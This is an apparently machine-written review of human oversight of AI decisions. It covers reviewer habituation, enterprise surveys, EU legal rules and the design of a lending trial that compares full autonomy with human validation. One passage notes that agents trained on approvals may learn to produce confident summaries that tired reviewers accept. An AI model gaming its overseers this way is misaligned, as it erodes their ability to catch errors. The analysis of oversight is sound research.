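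In Baum and Laux's terms, these users turned a gate into a switch. More interruptions don't necessarily mean more scrutiny, because users who have turned prompts off can no longer refuse a step at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions are also probably the ones for whom the agent works well.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study called *Habituation at the Gate*, which analysed more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As people gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Boredom could explain this pattern, but so could better agents or users learning to give them suitable tasks.

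### Losing the skill to review

Unlike fatigue, a reviewer's loss of skill can't be fixed by a break. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents wears down the skills people need to oversee them. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails.

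People who use an AI agent stop gathering evidence and working through alternatives themselves, so they get less practice at both. New staff may never learn the work. The agent also produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept, which would make oversight even harder.

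Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's, regularly do the work without AI, and take turns reviewing. They also recommend planting known errors to test reviewers and removing targets that reward volume over scrutiny. The Zhejiang lender and the software company that He and colleagues describe both had such targets.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree these would help, but point out that people need the same fading skills to use them, and that explanations can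 lead people to trust a system without good reason. Others expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences depends on the judgment of the people whose skills are declining.

The argument is plausible, but its evidence comes mostly from other kinds of automation, short studies and users' own reports. Measuring the loss directly would require testing the same reviewers on comparable errors over several years. Even if the reply to the first objection is right, people could still adapt by reviewing differently, for example by checking plans instead of single commands.

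Loss of skill doesn't clearly favour either arrangement. Staff who review AI decisions catch fewer errors as their skills fade, so an experiment lasting a few weeks may overstate how useful validation will be in its fifth year. But full autonomy gives staff even less practice. When the Zhejiang lender wanted human judgment again after two and a half years of automation, it could hire officers who had learned the work at other institutions. A lender that makes the same change after its competitors have also automated may find few such officers to hire.

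## What surveys and legal rules show about oversight in firms

Company records usually describe one firm. Surveys cover thousands, but they record what managers believe or are willing to say about their firms, and many of their sponsors sell AI services or software.

### What managers say their firms do

In August and September 2026, the research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for a survey commissioned by the technology consultancy Avanade. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that more than half said the AI their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The share ranged from 54% for generative AI tools to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents.

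That answer covers very different amounts of autonomy. According to Asianet Newsable's *Indian Firms Adopt Generative AI Yet Struggle to Measure Financial ROI*, only 19% said that generative AI completes defined processes from start to finish without routine approval, while 29% said it needs explicit approval before it acts. The 54% would include both a bank that uses generative AI to write up meeting notes and one that uses it to grant loans.

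In the same survey, 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. In answer to another question, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of those, or about 79% of all respondents, also wanted more effective controls. Avanade would profit from helping them, but the managers' other answers suggest the problem is real. 45% believed their people use AI output without checking it, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

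The technology publication VentureBeat asked a narrower question about changes to live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among respondents at firms with autonomous agents, 56% let some changes go live on automated checks alone or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July.

About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at firms with autonomous agents. In a random sample of that size, 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If July's group was equally large, the 19-point fall would have a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 31 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But these were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI. The share also fell among those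 people, from 88% to 61%, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a share of two-thirds in an earlier wave of 157 enterprises, apparently counting firms without agents. Counted the same way, August's figure is 47%, and July's would be about 63% if a similar share of firms had no agents. The earlier wave and July's roughly agree and August's is lower, which is too little evidence to call a trend.

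The August question also provides little evidence about high-risk decisions. Among respondents at firms with agents, only 32% already allowed changes without human review, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards this, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

Other surveys give quite different impressions of how common autonomy is. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (Caylent, 2026) reports one commissioned by Caylent, a cloud-services company.

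| Sponsor | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caylent | 200 senior leaders at large US and Canadian firms | Already run agents autonomously in production | 59.5% |
| Avanade | 3,600 decision-makers at large firms | Generative AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | 54% |
| VentureBeat | About 118 people at firms with agents | Already allow some low-risk changes without review | 32% |
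| Avanade | 3,600 decision-makers at large firms | Generative AI finishes defined processes without routine approval | 19% |
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other technologists | Rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human intervention | 63% |

These answers don't necessarily conflict. A firm could run one agent autonomously in production while most of its developers never let an agent finish a task alone. The 98% in Caylent's title is the share of leaders who could name conditions under which they would let agents change live systems on their own, so it could include a leader who would require ten years without an error.

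A survey for Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people verify more than two-thirds of the decisions AI agents make (Help Net Security, *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use*, 2026). Managers are unlikely to know the exact share unless their firm logs every decision and check. In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work (Fortune, 2025).

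The surveys largely agree that managers give AI more freedom where they think less can go wrong. This practice fits the claim that human validation suits high-risk decisions, but the surveys don't show that the practice is right, because none of them compares the same decisions with and without review.

### An experiment on what managers want

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* varied the type of task managers considered. In mid-2026 its researchers sent a one-page questionnaire to the heads of 11,748 German firms, and the final sample contained 1,435. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. A randomly chosen half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. The others read about tasks that require professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

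The managers then rated how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average for standardised tasks was 4.32. Describing the task as complex raised the average by about 0.15 (95% interval roughly 0.04 to 0.25), which is about a fifth of the 0.68 points by which it could have risen. The description had a larger effect on managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring someone, which fell by 0.54 points.

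Random assignment makes it likely that the description caused these differences. But the rating measures how much managers want review, and nobody in the experiment reviewed anything. Managers can answer "very important" without paying for an officer's time, and would probably give the same answer whether their firm's reviewers catch 80% of errors or none.

The researchers expected the effect because errors in complex work may be harder to detect and have more serious consequences. More serious consequences make review more valuable, but difficulty in detecting errors reduces that value. Suppose a missed error on a complex loan costs twice as much as one on a simple loan, but officers catch only half as large a share of the errors. At the same error rate, review then prevents the same losses on both, even though the manager has good reason to worry more about the complex loan.

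Complexity also differs from risk and uncertainty. A large loan to a firm with clean accounts may be simple but risky, and the experiment can't show how managers would rate such a loan.

### Why a survey cannot establish moderation

A researcher might try to test the moderation claim by asking managers to score their firm's AI autonomy $A$, its human oversight $O$ and its performance $P$, and then fitting

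$$P = b_0 + b_1A + b_2O + b_3(A \times O) + \varepsilon.$$

A positive $b_3$ would mean that firms with more oversight report a larger gain from autonomy, and a negative $b_3$ would mean that they report a smaller one. Neither result would show that oversight changes the actual gain.

One manager gives all three scores, so a manager's enthusiasm for the firm's AI can raise them together. This mostly inflates $b_1$ and $b_2$, but the limits of the scale can distort $b_3$ too. Suppose autonomy and oversight each add 1.2 points to performance, whatever the level of the other. A firm with neither scores 3 out of 5, and a firm with one of them scores 4.2. A firm with both should score 5.4, but the scale stops at 5. The estimated $b_3$ is then −0.4, which wrongly suggests that oversight reduces the value of autonomy, purely because of the scale's upper limit.

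The performance score may be a guess. In the Avanade survey, 74% of Indian respondents said their organisation did not yet have a formal calculation of its returns from AI that finance or senior leaders had reviewed. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* reports that 42.6% of Brazilian managers said AI projects often count as successes even when they deliver little value or nobody has measured the results.

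Better-run firms may also have both stronger oversight and better results. Suppose a well-run firm gains €10 per decision from autonomy and a badly run one loses €5, regardless of oversight. If 80% of firms with strong oversight are well run, that group gains an average of €7 per decision. If only 20% of firms with weak oversight are well run, that group loses an average of €2. A regression of these results on oversight would show a €9 difference between the groups, all of it due to management.

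Boomi's *86% Of Enterprises Have Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports a Forrester Consulting survey that groups firms by how ready they are to operate agents, as judged by their governance, integration and similar features. In the top quarter, 55% of respondents reported high confidence in their agents' actions, compared with 22% in the bottom quarter. Boomi, which sells software for connecting business systems, concludes that integration builds trust. But good managers could equally have produced the integration, the governance and the reliable agents. The survey also relied on the same 409 respondents to describe both their firm's readiness and its benefits.

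Firms also add oversight where they expect problems, which can make useful review look harmful. Suppose a bank doesn't review its standard loans, and 1% of them fail. Without review, 6% of its riskier loans would fail, but officers review those loans and reduce the rate to 4%. Reviewed loans then fail four times as often as unreviewed ones, even though review prevented a third of the failures among the riskier loans.

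Even the sign of $b_3$ is hard to interpret, because good management makes oversight look better than it is and expected trouble makes it look worse. Control variables help only with differences that the questionnaire measured. Firm-wide scores add another difficulty, because a bank that automates small loans and reviews large ones could report high autonomy and high oversight even though no single loan had both.

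### What EU law asks of the overseer

Some firms report human oversight partly because the law requires it, or soon will. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

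A person can have these abilities without approving each case, so by Baum and Laux's test, a switch seems to satisfy most of the article. For remote biometric identification, however, the article generally forbids the system's user to act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, which shows that the legislators could require a gate when they wanted one. A bank might comply with Article 14 under full autonomy if it let its AI lend within limits while trained staff watched and could intervene, depending on how courts and regulators read "effectively".

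The article also sets no minimum catch rate or time per file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The analysis also describes the duty to enable awareness of over-reliance as difficult to enforce. A supplier can warn loan officers about over-reliance, but the bank decides how much time they get for each file. A separate article partly addresses this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

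Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses of AI. They include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or are used in hiring, promotion and dismissal. Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, are also on the list. Ordinary retail pricing, investment decisions and most changes to business software are not, however expensive a mistake might be for the firm.

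The creditworthiness entry covers natural persons, so the bakery's application for €200,000 would count as high-risk if the owner trades in their own name. If the bakery is a limited company, its application generally would not, unless the bank also scored the owner. The Act classifies risk by the harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the break-even condition depends on the bank's own losses.

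A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave firms more time to prepare. It moved the start of the high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

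### The right not to face a machine alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The article allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

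Full autonomy can therefore be lawful for personal loans if a refused applicant can appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. That person reviews only the decisions that applicants contest. If no exception applies, the bank needs a human to take part in the decision itself, and a signature may not be enough. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses an applicant. A bank whose officers sign every decision could thus pay for a hybrid arrangement and still be subject to the rules for automated decisions.

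### What the law does to the evidence

Where full autonomy is unlawful, a firm can't randomly assign real customers to it. The American car lender in Jansen and colleagues' study could send half of its applications to a machine. A European lender would need one of Article 22's exceptions before repeating the experiment on consumers. Without an exception, researchers can estimate the value of full autonomy only by simulation, which replays past cases, or in *shadow mode*, which records the AI's decisions on current cases without putting them into effect.

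Both methods leave gaps in the evidence. Suppose officers refuse 80 applicants whom the shadow AI would have approved, and that a good loan earns €6,000 while a bad one loses €90,000. The AI would have gained €480,000 on these loans if everyone repaid, broken even if five people defaulted, and lost €288,000 if eight did. The bank can't know how many would have defaulted because it never made the loans, which is the selective-labels problem again. Whether autonomy is better or worse than human–AI decisions may depend on that number. The bank also can't learn from shadow mode how customers react to a decision they know a machine made, which mattered at the German savings bank.

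The law therefore affects which evidence exists. Direct comparisons with full autonomy are easiest to run on decisions that the law does not restrict, such as software changes or credit between companies, and the results may not apply to consumer lending.

### Accountability and the right to contest

A person might deserve a human decision even if a machine would decide more accurately. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, compares the disagreement over this to a debate in democratic theory about *input legitimacy* (whether the right people made a decision) and *output legitimacy* (whether the decision has good results). Nearly all the evidence on catch rates and profits concerns output legitimacy. On an input view, the bakery's owner is entitled to an answer from someone who can give reasons, hear objections and take the blame.

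Salgado-Criado doubts that accountability requires a person to approve each decision. If a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be held responsible, although no person decided how the lift would move. A bank could likewise be held responsible for its AI's loans without an officer approving each one. The choice of overseer would then depend on who or what does the job better, and for some tasks that may be another machine.

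The comparison with a lift works well for blame but less well for the right to contest. An injured passenger knows something went wrong, whereas a refused applicant can't tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one unless somebody explains the decision. The owner may also know about the roadworks when the bank does not. An appeal gives the bank this soft information at a modest cost, because only applicants who think the refusal was wrong have a reason to appeal.

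Appeals correct wrong refusals, which mainly hurt applicants. Hardly anyone contests a loan they should not have received, so appeals rarely correct the wrong approvals that usually cost the bank most. A bank worried about its own losses would still have to decide whether checking approvals would save more than it costs.

Critics object that human oversight can get a weak system accepted even though it still performs poorly. Suppose a bank's AI is wrong on 12% of applications, and its board would reject it on that record. The bank adds officers, who have four minutes per file and catch 30% of the errors, and the board approves the system because people now have the final say. If the officers never override a correct decision, 8.4% of the decisions are still wrong. Salgado-Criado cites research by Green and Kak on this false sense of security. Salgado-Criado also cites Wagner's criticism that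 the overseer can become a scapegoat who deflects responsibility from the company, as could easily happen to officers with so little time per file.

This criticism applies differently to the two laws. The AI Act states that oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so evidence that overseers miss most errors is a direct reason not to rely on oversight. The right to contest a decision does not depend on how often appeals succeed, but it is of little use if the person hearing the appeal can't change the decision.

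Ben Green, a critic of human-oversight rules, argues that institutions should justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Under his proposal, the bank would have to measure what share of the AI's errors its officers catch before it could cite their presence as a reason to use the AI.

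## Studies that could separate the value of autonomy from the value of review

None of the field experiments described so far randomly assigned a firm's cases to either full autonomy or human validation while also varying oversight. The American car lender tested full autonomy but no hybrid, and the trade creditors tested two hybrids but not full autonomy. A trial that included both could test four explanations of what review adds, because the explanations predict different results as risk and oversight increase.

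### Four explanations and what they predict

In the *error-correction* account, officers remove some of the AI's mistakes. *Careful Judge* (2026), which studies when an AI should pass cases to people, uses the purest version of this account, in which the person's answer is always right. Under that assumption, more review can only improve decisions, and the improvement is worth more when each error costs more.

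On the *relative-knowledge* account, review helps only where the officer knows something that the AI doesn't, as in Amin and colleagues' model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives a related condition for a person deciding whether to use an AI's estimate. The more their errors coincide, the better the AI and the worse the person must be before using the estimate is sure to help. The same reasoning should hold with the roles swapped, so an officer who shares most of the AI's mistakes adds little unless the officer is very good or the AI is poor. Giving officers more power then increases both the good they do where they have heard about the roadworks and the harm they do where they have only the accounts that the AI has already read. A larger loss per error has the same effect.

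The *limited-effort* account holds that review improves decisions while officers have time to look and errors to find, but that beyond some point they check each file less carefully as the number of files grows. Better AI can also make review less careful. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study of clinicians who prescribe with computer support, warns that people rely more on highly accurate systems and so are less able to notice the rare failure.

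According to the *acceptance* account, a hybrid's value comes from customers' trust, regardless of its accuracy, as in the experiment at the German savings bank. Staff may also react to an AI's autonomy. *Power Calibration and Delegation in Human–Agentic AI Interaction* (Nguyen and Nallaperuma, 2026) proposes a conceptual model in which autonomy settings change how much power users feel they have, which can lead to either trust or resistance.

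| Account | Effect of higher risk on the hybrid's lead | Effect of more review on the hybrid's lead | Where the lead should vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Lead grows | Lead grows steadily | Where the AI makes no errors |
| Relative knowledge | Lead or deficit grows | Lead or deficit grows | Where officers know nothing extra |
| Limited effort | Lead grows if officers share the loss | Lead grows, then shrinks | Where officers are overloaded or errors are very rare |
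| Acceptance | Lead grows if customers want reassurance | No change | Where no customer has to agree |

These predictions leave out the cost of review. Once the bank subtracts officers' wages, even a perfect filter can produce a hump in profit, because officers find fewer errors in the tenth minute on a file than in the first, but both minutes cost the same. A hump in profit is therefore not evidence that officers are tired. The limited-effort account makes the stronger prediction that serious errors become more common, so a trial has to report errors and costs separately.

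More than one explanation may be true, perhaps for different kinds of loan. If extra review does harm only on files where officers have no information of their own, relative knowledge explains the harm better than fatigue does. If the harm appears on all kinds of file and disappears when officers get fewer files, limited effort explains it better.

### Setting up the trial

Suppose the bank runs the trial on loans to limited companies, since the GDPR's limits on automated decisions protect individuals. It uses the same version of the AI throughout and records the AI's proposal and confidence for every application before anyone decides. It sorts applications by possible loss (large or small) and by the AI's confidence (high or low), using cut-offs written down in advance. If the bank chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, it could nearly always find some group of loans for which one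 arrangement seemed better.

The fact-checking experiment is a good model for this preparation. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) set out its analysis plan in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. They converted GPT-4o's raw scores into calibrated probabilities by sorting 41,969 statements into 200 groups by score and taking the share of true statements in each group. After the first stage, they filed an amendment that fixed the cut-offs for automation and the five policies before the second stage began. It also disclosed that they had added the fifth policy and reduced the number of statements per policy from ten to eight. They kept the design out of the public registry while the experiment ran so that participants would not learn of it. A bank would likewise have to keep some details from its officers, such as which files contain planted errors.

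Within each stratum, the bank randomly assigns each application to full autonomy or validation, and to basic or tight supervision. This works well for a cap on loan size or an automatic document check, because the bank can apply either to one loan and not the next. A monitor that switches off the whole model affects every loan at once. To test it, the bank would have to randomly assign whole branches or regions, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

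Officers in the validation group then work at one of three speeds, spending five, twenty or forty minutes on each file. In a six-hour day, that is 72, 18 or 9 files. The bank needs at least three speeds because two could not show whether results peak in between. It should keep each officer at the same speed for a whole week instead of varying it by file. Otherwise, officers could save energy on the five-minute files for the forty-minute ones, which would hide any effect of fatigue.

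The bank must tell officers how they may use the time, because telling them to reread the accounts could have the opposite effect from telling them to phone suppliers. It could also assign these instructions at random, which would test the relative-knowledge account more directly than varying the number of minutes.

### What to record

The bank logs the AI's proposal in every group. Without that record, researchers could not tell whether a validated loan that went bad reflected an AI error that the officer missed or an error that the officer introduced.

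To learn what officers know that the AI doesn't, the bank can ask for their view before they see the AI's proposal. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which studies people and AI rating manuscripts, isolates the part of a human rating that the AI's ratings do not predict. The bank could do the same with officers' first estimates of default. But asking first may change the review. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) varied whether people judging simulated criminal cases received AI support before or after making their own judgment, and found that incorrect support affected those judgments. A bank that normally shows the proposal first should therefore ask for a prior view on only a random sample of files, and analyse those separately.

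Officers may not put effort into all the minutes they are assigned, so the trial also needs to measure what they do. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long participants spent on each statement, whether they clicked a link to search for its subject, and whether they said they had used outside sources. A bank could record which documents officers opened and whom they phoned. These records can still overstate attention. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people followed a wrong recommendation even though they had opened information that was enough to show it was wrong.

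Planting errors in some files comes closer to measuring how well reviewers detect mistakes. The bank can't do this in the autonomous group, because nobody would catch the errors before they took effect, so it leaves the files with planted errors out when it compares the two arrangements.

Planting errors can change the catch rate. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which people looking for targets on a screen missed a larger share of them when targets were rarer. If 0.5% of the AI's proposals are wrong and the bank plants errors in another 5%, officers meet errors about eleven times as often as in ordinary work, and probably catch a larger share of them. The bank can limit this problem by planting errors at 0.5%, 1% and 2% for different officers. If officers who see fewer planted errors catch a smaller share, the catch rate in ordinary work is probably lower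 still.

Announcing the planted errors also distorts the results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants warned about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. All officers should therefore get the same announcement. The bonus that Yin and colleagues propose for catching planted errors should be tested in a separate comparison, because officers in ordinary review don't receive one. If a firm can't make its AI fail on purpose, Yin and colleagues suggest adding real cases that the AI gets wrong. This is less attractive because it changes the mix of cases that people see.

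A separate experiment can test whether customers are more likely to accept a loan when they know an officer reviewed it. The bank can mention the officer's review in the offer letters for a random half of the validated loans and omit it from the rest. Every letter is truthful and the offers are equally good on average, so a difference in acceptance rates can be attributed to the mention. The bank should also count the applicants who go elsewhere while they wait for an officer, because delay lowers acceptance and could cancel the benefit of trust.

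Finally, sorting loans by the AI's confidence tests the effect of ambiguity, but not of uncertainty about the error rate. Testing the latter requires loans of a kind on which the AI has no track record. The bank could add a stratum of such loans, for example from a region it has just entered, or run the trial long enough to cover an event like the jump in energy prices. Otherwise, the trial would test only half of the claim about risk and uncertainty.

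### The regression in words

Let $Y$ be the value of a case to the bank in euros, after losses, officers' time and delay. Let $A=1$ for full autonomy and 0 for validation, $S=1$ for tight supervision and 0 for basic, and $R=1$ for a large possible loss and 0 for a small one. The bank fits

$$Y = b_0 + b_1A + b_2S + b_3R + b_4AS + b_5AR + b_6SR + b_7ASR + \varepsilon.$$

For this regression, validation means the twenty-minute review. Suppose the eight groups have the following average values per application, in invented figures.

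| Group | Small loss, basic supervision | Small loss, tight supervision | Large loss, basic supervision | Large loss, tight supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | €60 | €63 | €150 | €190 |
| Validation | €52 | €53 | €210 | €220 |
| $D$ | +€8 | +€10 | −€60 | −€30 |

The coefficients describe these eight averages in a different form.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
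| $b_0$ | Value of a validated small-loss loan under basic supervision | €52 |
| $b_1$ | $D$ for small-loss loans under basic supervision | +€8 |
| $b_2$ | What tight supervision adds to validated small-loss loans | +€1 |
| $b_3$ | How much more a validated large-loss loan is worth than a small-loss one, under basic supervision | +€158 |
| $b_4$ | How much tight supervision changes $D$ for small-loss loans | +€2 |
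| $b_5$ | How much $D$ for large-loss loans differs from $D$ for small-loss loans, under basic supervision | −€68 |
| $b_6$ | How much more tight supervision adds to validated large-loss loans than to validated small-loss ones | +€9 |
| $b_7$ | How much more tight supervision changes $D$ for large-loss loans than for small-loss ones | +€28 |

Validation does better than autonomy on large-loss loans when $b_1 + b_5$ is negative, and here the sum is −€60. A negative $b_5$ is not enough, because if $b_1$ were +€100, the same $b_5$ of −€68 would leave autonomy ahead at both levels of risk. Tighter supervision changes $D$ by $b_4$ on small-loss loans and by $b_4 + b_7$ on large-loss loans. In the example, it raises $D$ by €30 on large-loss loans, which halves autonomy's disadvantage.

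Because $A$ and $S$ are assigned at random, better management can't explain their effects, as it could in a similar-looking regression on survey scores. $R$ is not assigned at random, and large loans may also be more complicated or go to older firms. So $b_5$ and $b_7$ show that $D$ differs between two kinds of loan, but they don't prove that the size of the loss is the reason.

In a second comparison, the bank tests the effect of review time by calculating $D$ separately for the five-, twenty- and forty-minute reviews at each level of risk, always against the same autonomous group. Fitting a single straight line to the three results would hide a rise followed by a fall. If going from five to twenty minutes lowers $D$ by €3 on small-loss loans and by €50 on large-loss loans, oversight matters more when risk is high, which is the strongest version of the moderation claim.

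### How many cases the trial needs

Serious errors are rare, so the trial has to be large. Suppose their rate is $p_1$ under autonomy and $p_2$ under validation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With error rates of 2% and 1%, the fraction is $0.0295/0.0001 = 295$ and $n$ is about 2,300. At 0.2% and 0.1%, the numerator falls to about a tenth of its previous value but the denominator falls to a hundredth, so $n$ rises to about 23,500. Validation halves the error rate in both examples, but detecting the benefit requires a sample about ten times as large when the AI makes fewer errors.

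Detecting an interaction takes more cases because it means comparing four averages, each with its own random error. Suppose a study combines autonomy or validation with basic or tight supervision, and the serious error rate is 1% under validation with tight supervision and 2% in the other three cells. The numerator becomes $3 \times 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0687$, and each cell needs about 5,400 cases. If the rate is lower in only one of eight cells, as when tight supervision helps validation only on large-loss loans, each cell needs about 11,500 cases, or 92,000 in all.

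These figures assume that every case is independent. Cases that share an officer are not, because a careless officer may miss errors on all of them. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per officer and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between officers. Suppose 1% of validated loans contain serious errors on average, and the rates of individual officers have a standard deviation of half a point. Then $\rho$ is about 0.0025. With 200 files per officer, the factor is 1.5.

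The factor applies only to the variance of the validated cases, because autonomous cases have no officer. The last column of the next table assumes 200 files per officer and a standard deviation of officers' error rates that is always half their average. For the four-cell test, it also assumes that different officers work under basic and tight supervision.

| Serious errors to tell apart | Cases per group if independent | Cases per group with shared officers |
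|---|---|---|
| 2% under autonomy, 1% under validation | 2,300 | 2,700 |
| 0.2% under autonomy, 0.1% under validation | 23,500 | 23,900 |
| 1% in one of four cells, 2% in the other three | 5,400 | 7,300 |

The four-cell test would therefore need about 29,000 cases. The Zhejiang lender's data covered 18,490 loans in one year, so a firm of that size would need more than a year and a half to collect enough cases, plus the time loans take to default. A large car lender could finish much sooner, and software changes would be easier still to test because many faults show up within days.

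With 2,700 validated loans and 200 per officer, the first comparison would involve only 14 officers, so one unusual officer could sway the result. Fifty officers with 54 loans each would be better. If the same officers work under both basic and tight supervision, their personal habits largely cancel out of the comparison, although what they learn under one level of supervision may affect their work under the other.

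Agarwal and colleagues faced the same problem with statements and participants. They planned to cluster the analysis by both, because one statement may be hard for everybody. With the planned 2,000 participants, they expected an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points.

Planted errors help because measuring a catch rate takes far fewer observations than measuring losses. If two groups of officers catch 30% and 50% of planted errors, about 90 planted errors per group are enough to detect the difference, before correcting for the same officer reviewing several of them. A bank could therefore learn within months whether longer reviews catch more of the errors it knows how to plant, though learning whether they prevent losses would take much longer.

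### Comparing three arrangements when people must decide

Many firms can't let an AI decide alone, because the law forbids it or the board won't accept the risk. A lender can still run the AI in shadow mode, which shows where it and the loan officers disagree, but not whether the applicants the officers refused would have repaid.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a firm can still learn a lot when a person makes every decision. The study randomizes only whether that person sees the AI's recommendation. The next table applies this design to the bank, with invented results for 1,000 applications in each group.

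| What happened | Officers who did not see the AI's recommendation | Officers who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| AI would approve; officer approved, borrower repaid | 590 | 615 |
| AI would approve; officer approved, borrower defaulted | 30 | 25 |
| AI would approve; officer refused | 80 | 60 |
| AI would refuse; officer approved, borrower repaid | 48 | 34 |
| AI would refuse; officer approved, borrower defaulted | 12 | 6 |
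| AI would refuse; officer refused | 240 | 260 |

Officers with and without the AI can be compared even though nobody knows how many good applicants either group refused. Defaults fell from 42 without the AI to 31 with it, so officers with the AI made 11 fewer wrong approvals. They also approved 649 good borrowers instead of 638. Because random assignment gave each group about the same number of good applicants, approving 11 more means wrongly refusing about 11 fewer. In total, officers with the AI made about 22 fewer errors.

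The comparison with full autonomy is harder, because the AI did not decide any application alone in this design. When officers who saw the recommendation approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the outcome is known. They were right on 34 of these loans and wrong on six, so the AI would have made 28 more errors. These officers also refused 60 applicants whom the AI would have approved, and it is unknown how many of them would have repaid. If $g$ of them would have repaid, the AI would have made $60-2g$ more errors than the officers on this group.

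If we look only at the group that saw the recommendation, $g$ could be anything from 0 to 60. In the other group, 30 of the borrowers whom the AI would have approved defaulted, compared with 25 of those who got loans from officers who saw the recommendation. If the groups are alike, the 60 refused applicants must include about five who would have defaulted, so $g$ is at most 55. The AI alone would therefore have made between 22 fewer and 88 more errors than the hybrid per 1,000 applications.

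Ben-Michael and colleagues derive these limits in general form and prove that the data allow no narrower ones without further assumptions. When both kinds of error count equally, the range is at most twice as wide as the share of cases that the AI would approve and people refuse. The method is therefore most informative where people and the AI mostly agree. It also works for an AI that nobody in the study used, as long as researchers can calculate what it would have decided in each case.

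The range in the example doesn't show which arrangement is better, even when the outcomes are converted into money. If a default costs €90,000 and a good loan earns €6,000, the AI alone could have earned up to €216,000 more than the hybrid per 1,000 applications, or about €5.1 million less. The AI alone would have earned more if fewer than about 12% of the 60 refused applicants would have defaulted.

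### What the method found in a court

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released people without a deposit or required cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when it was shown, but made about as many errors as without it, measured by whether people would be arrested for a new crime if released.

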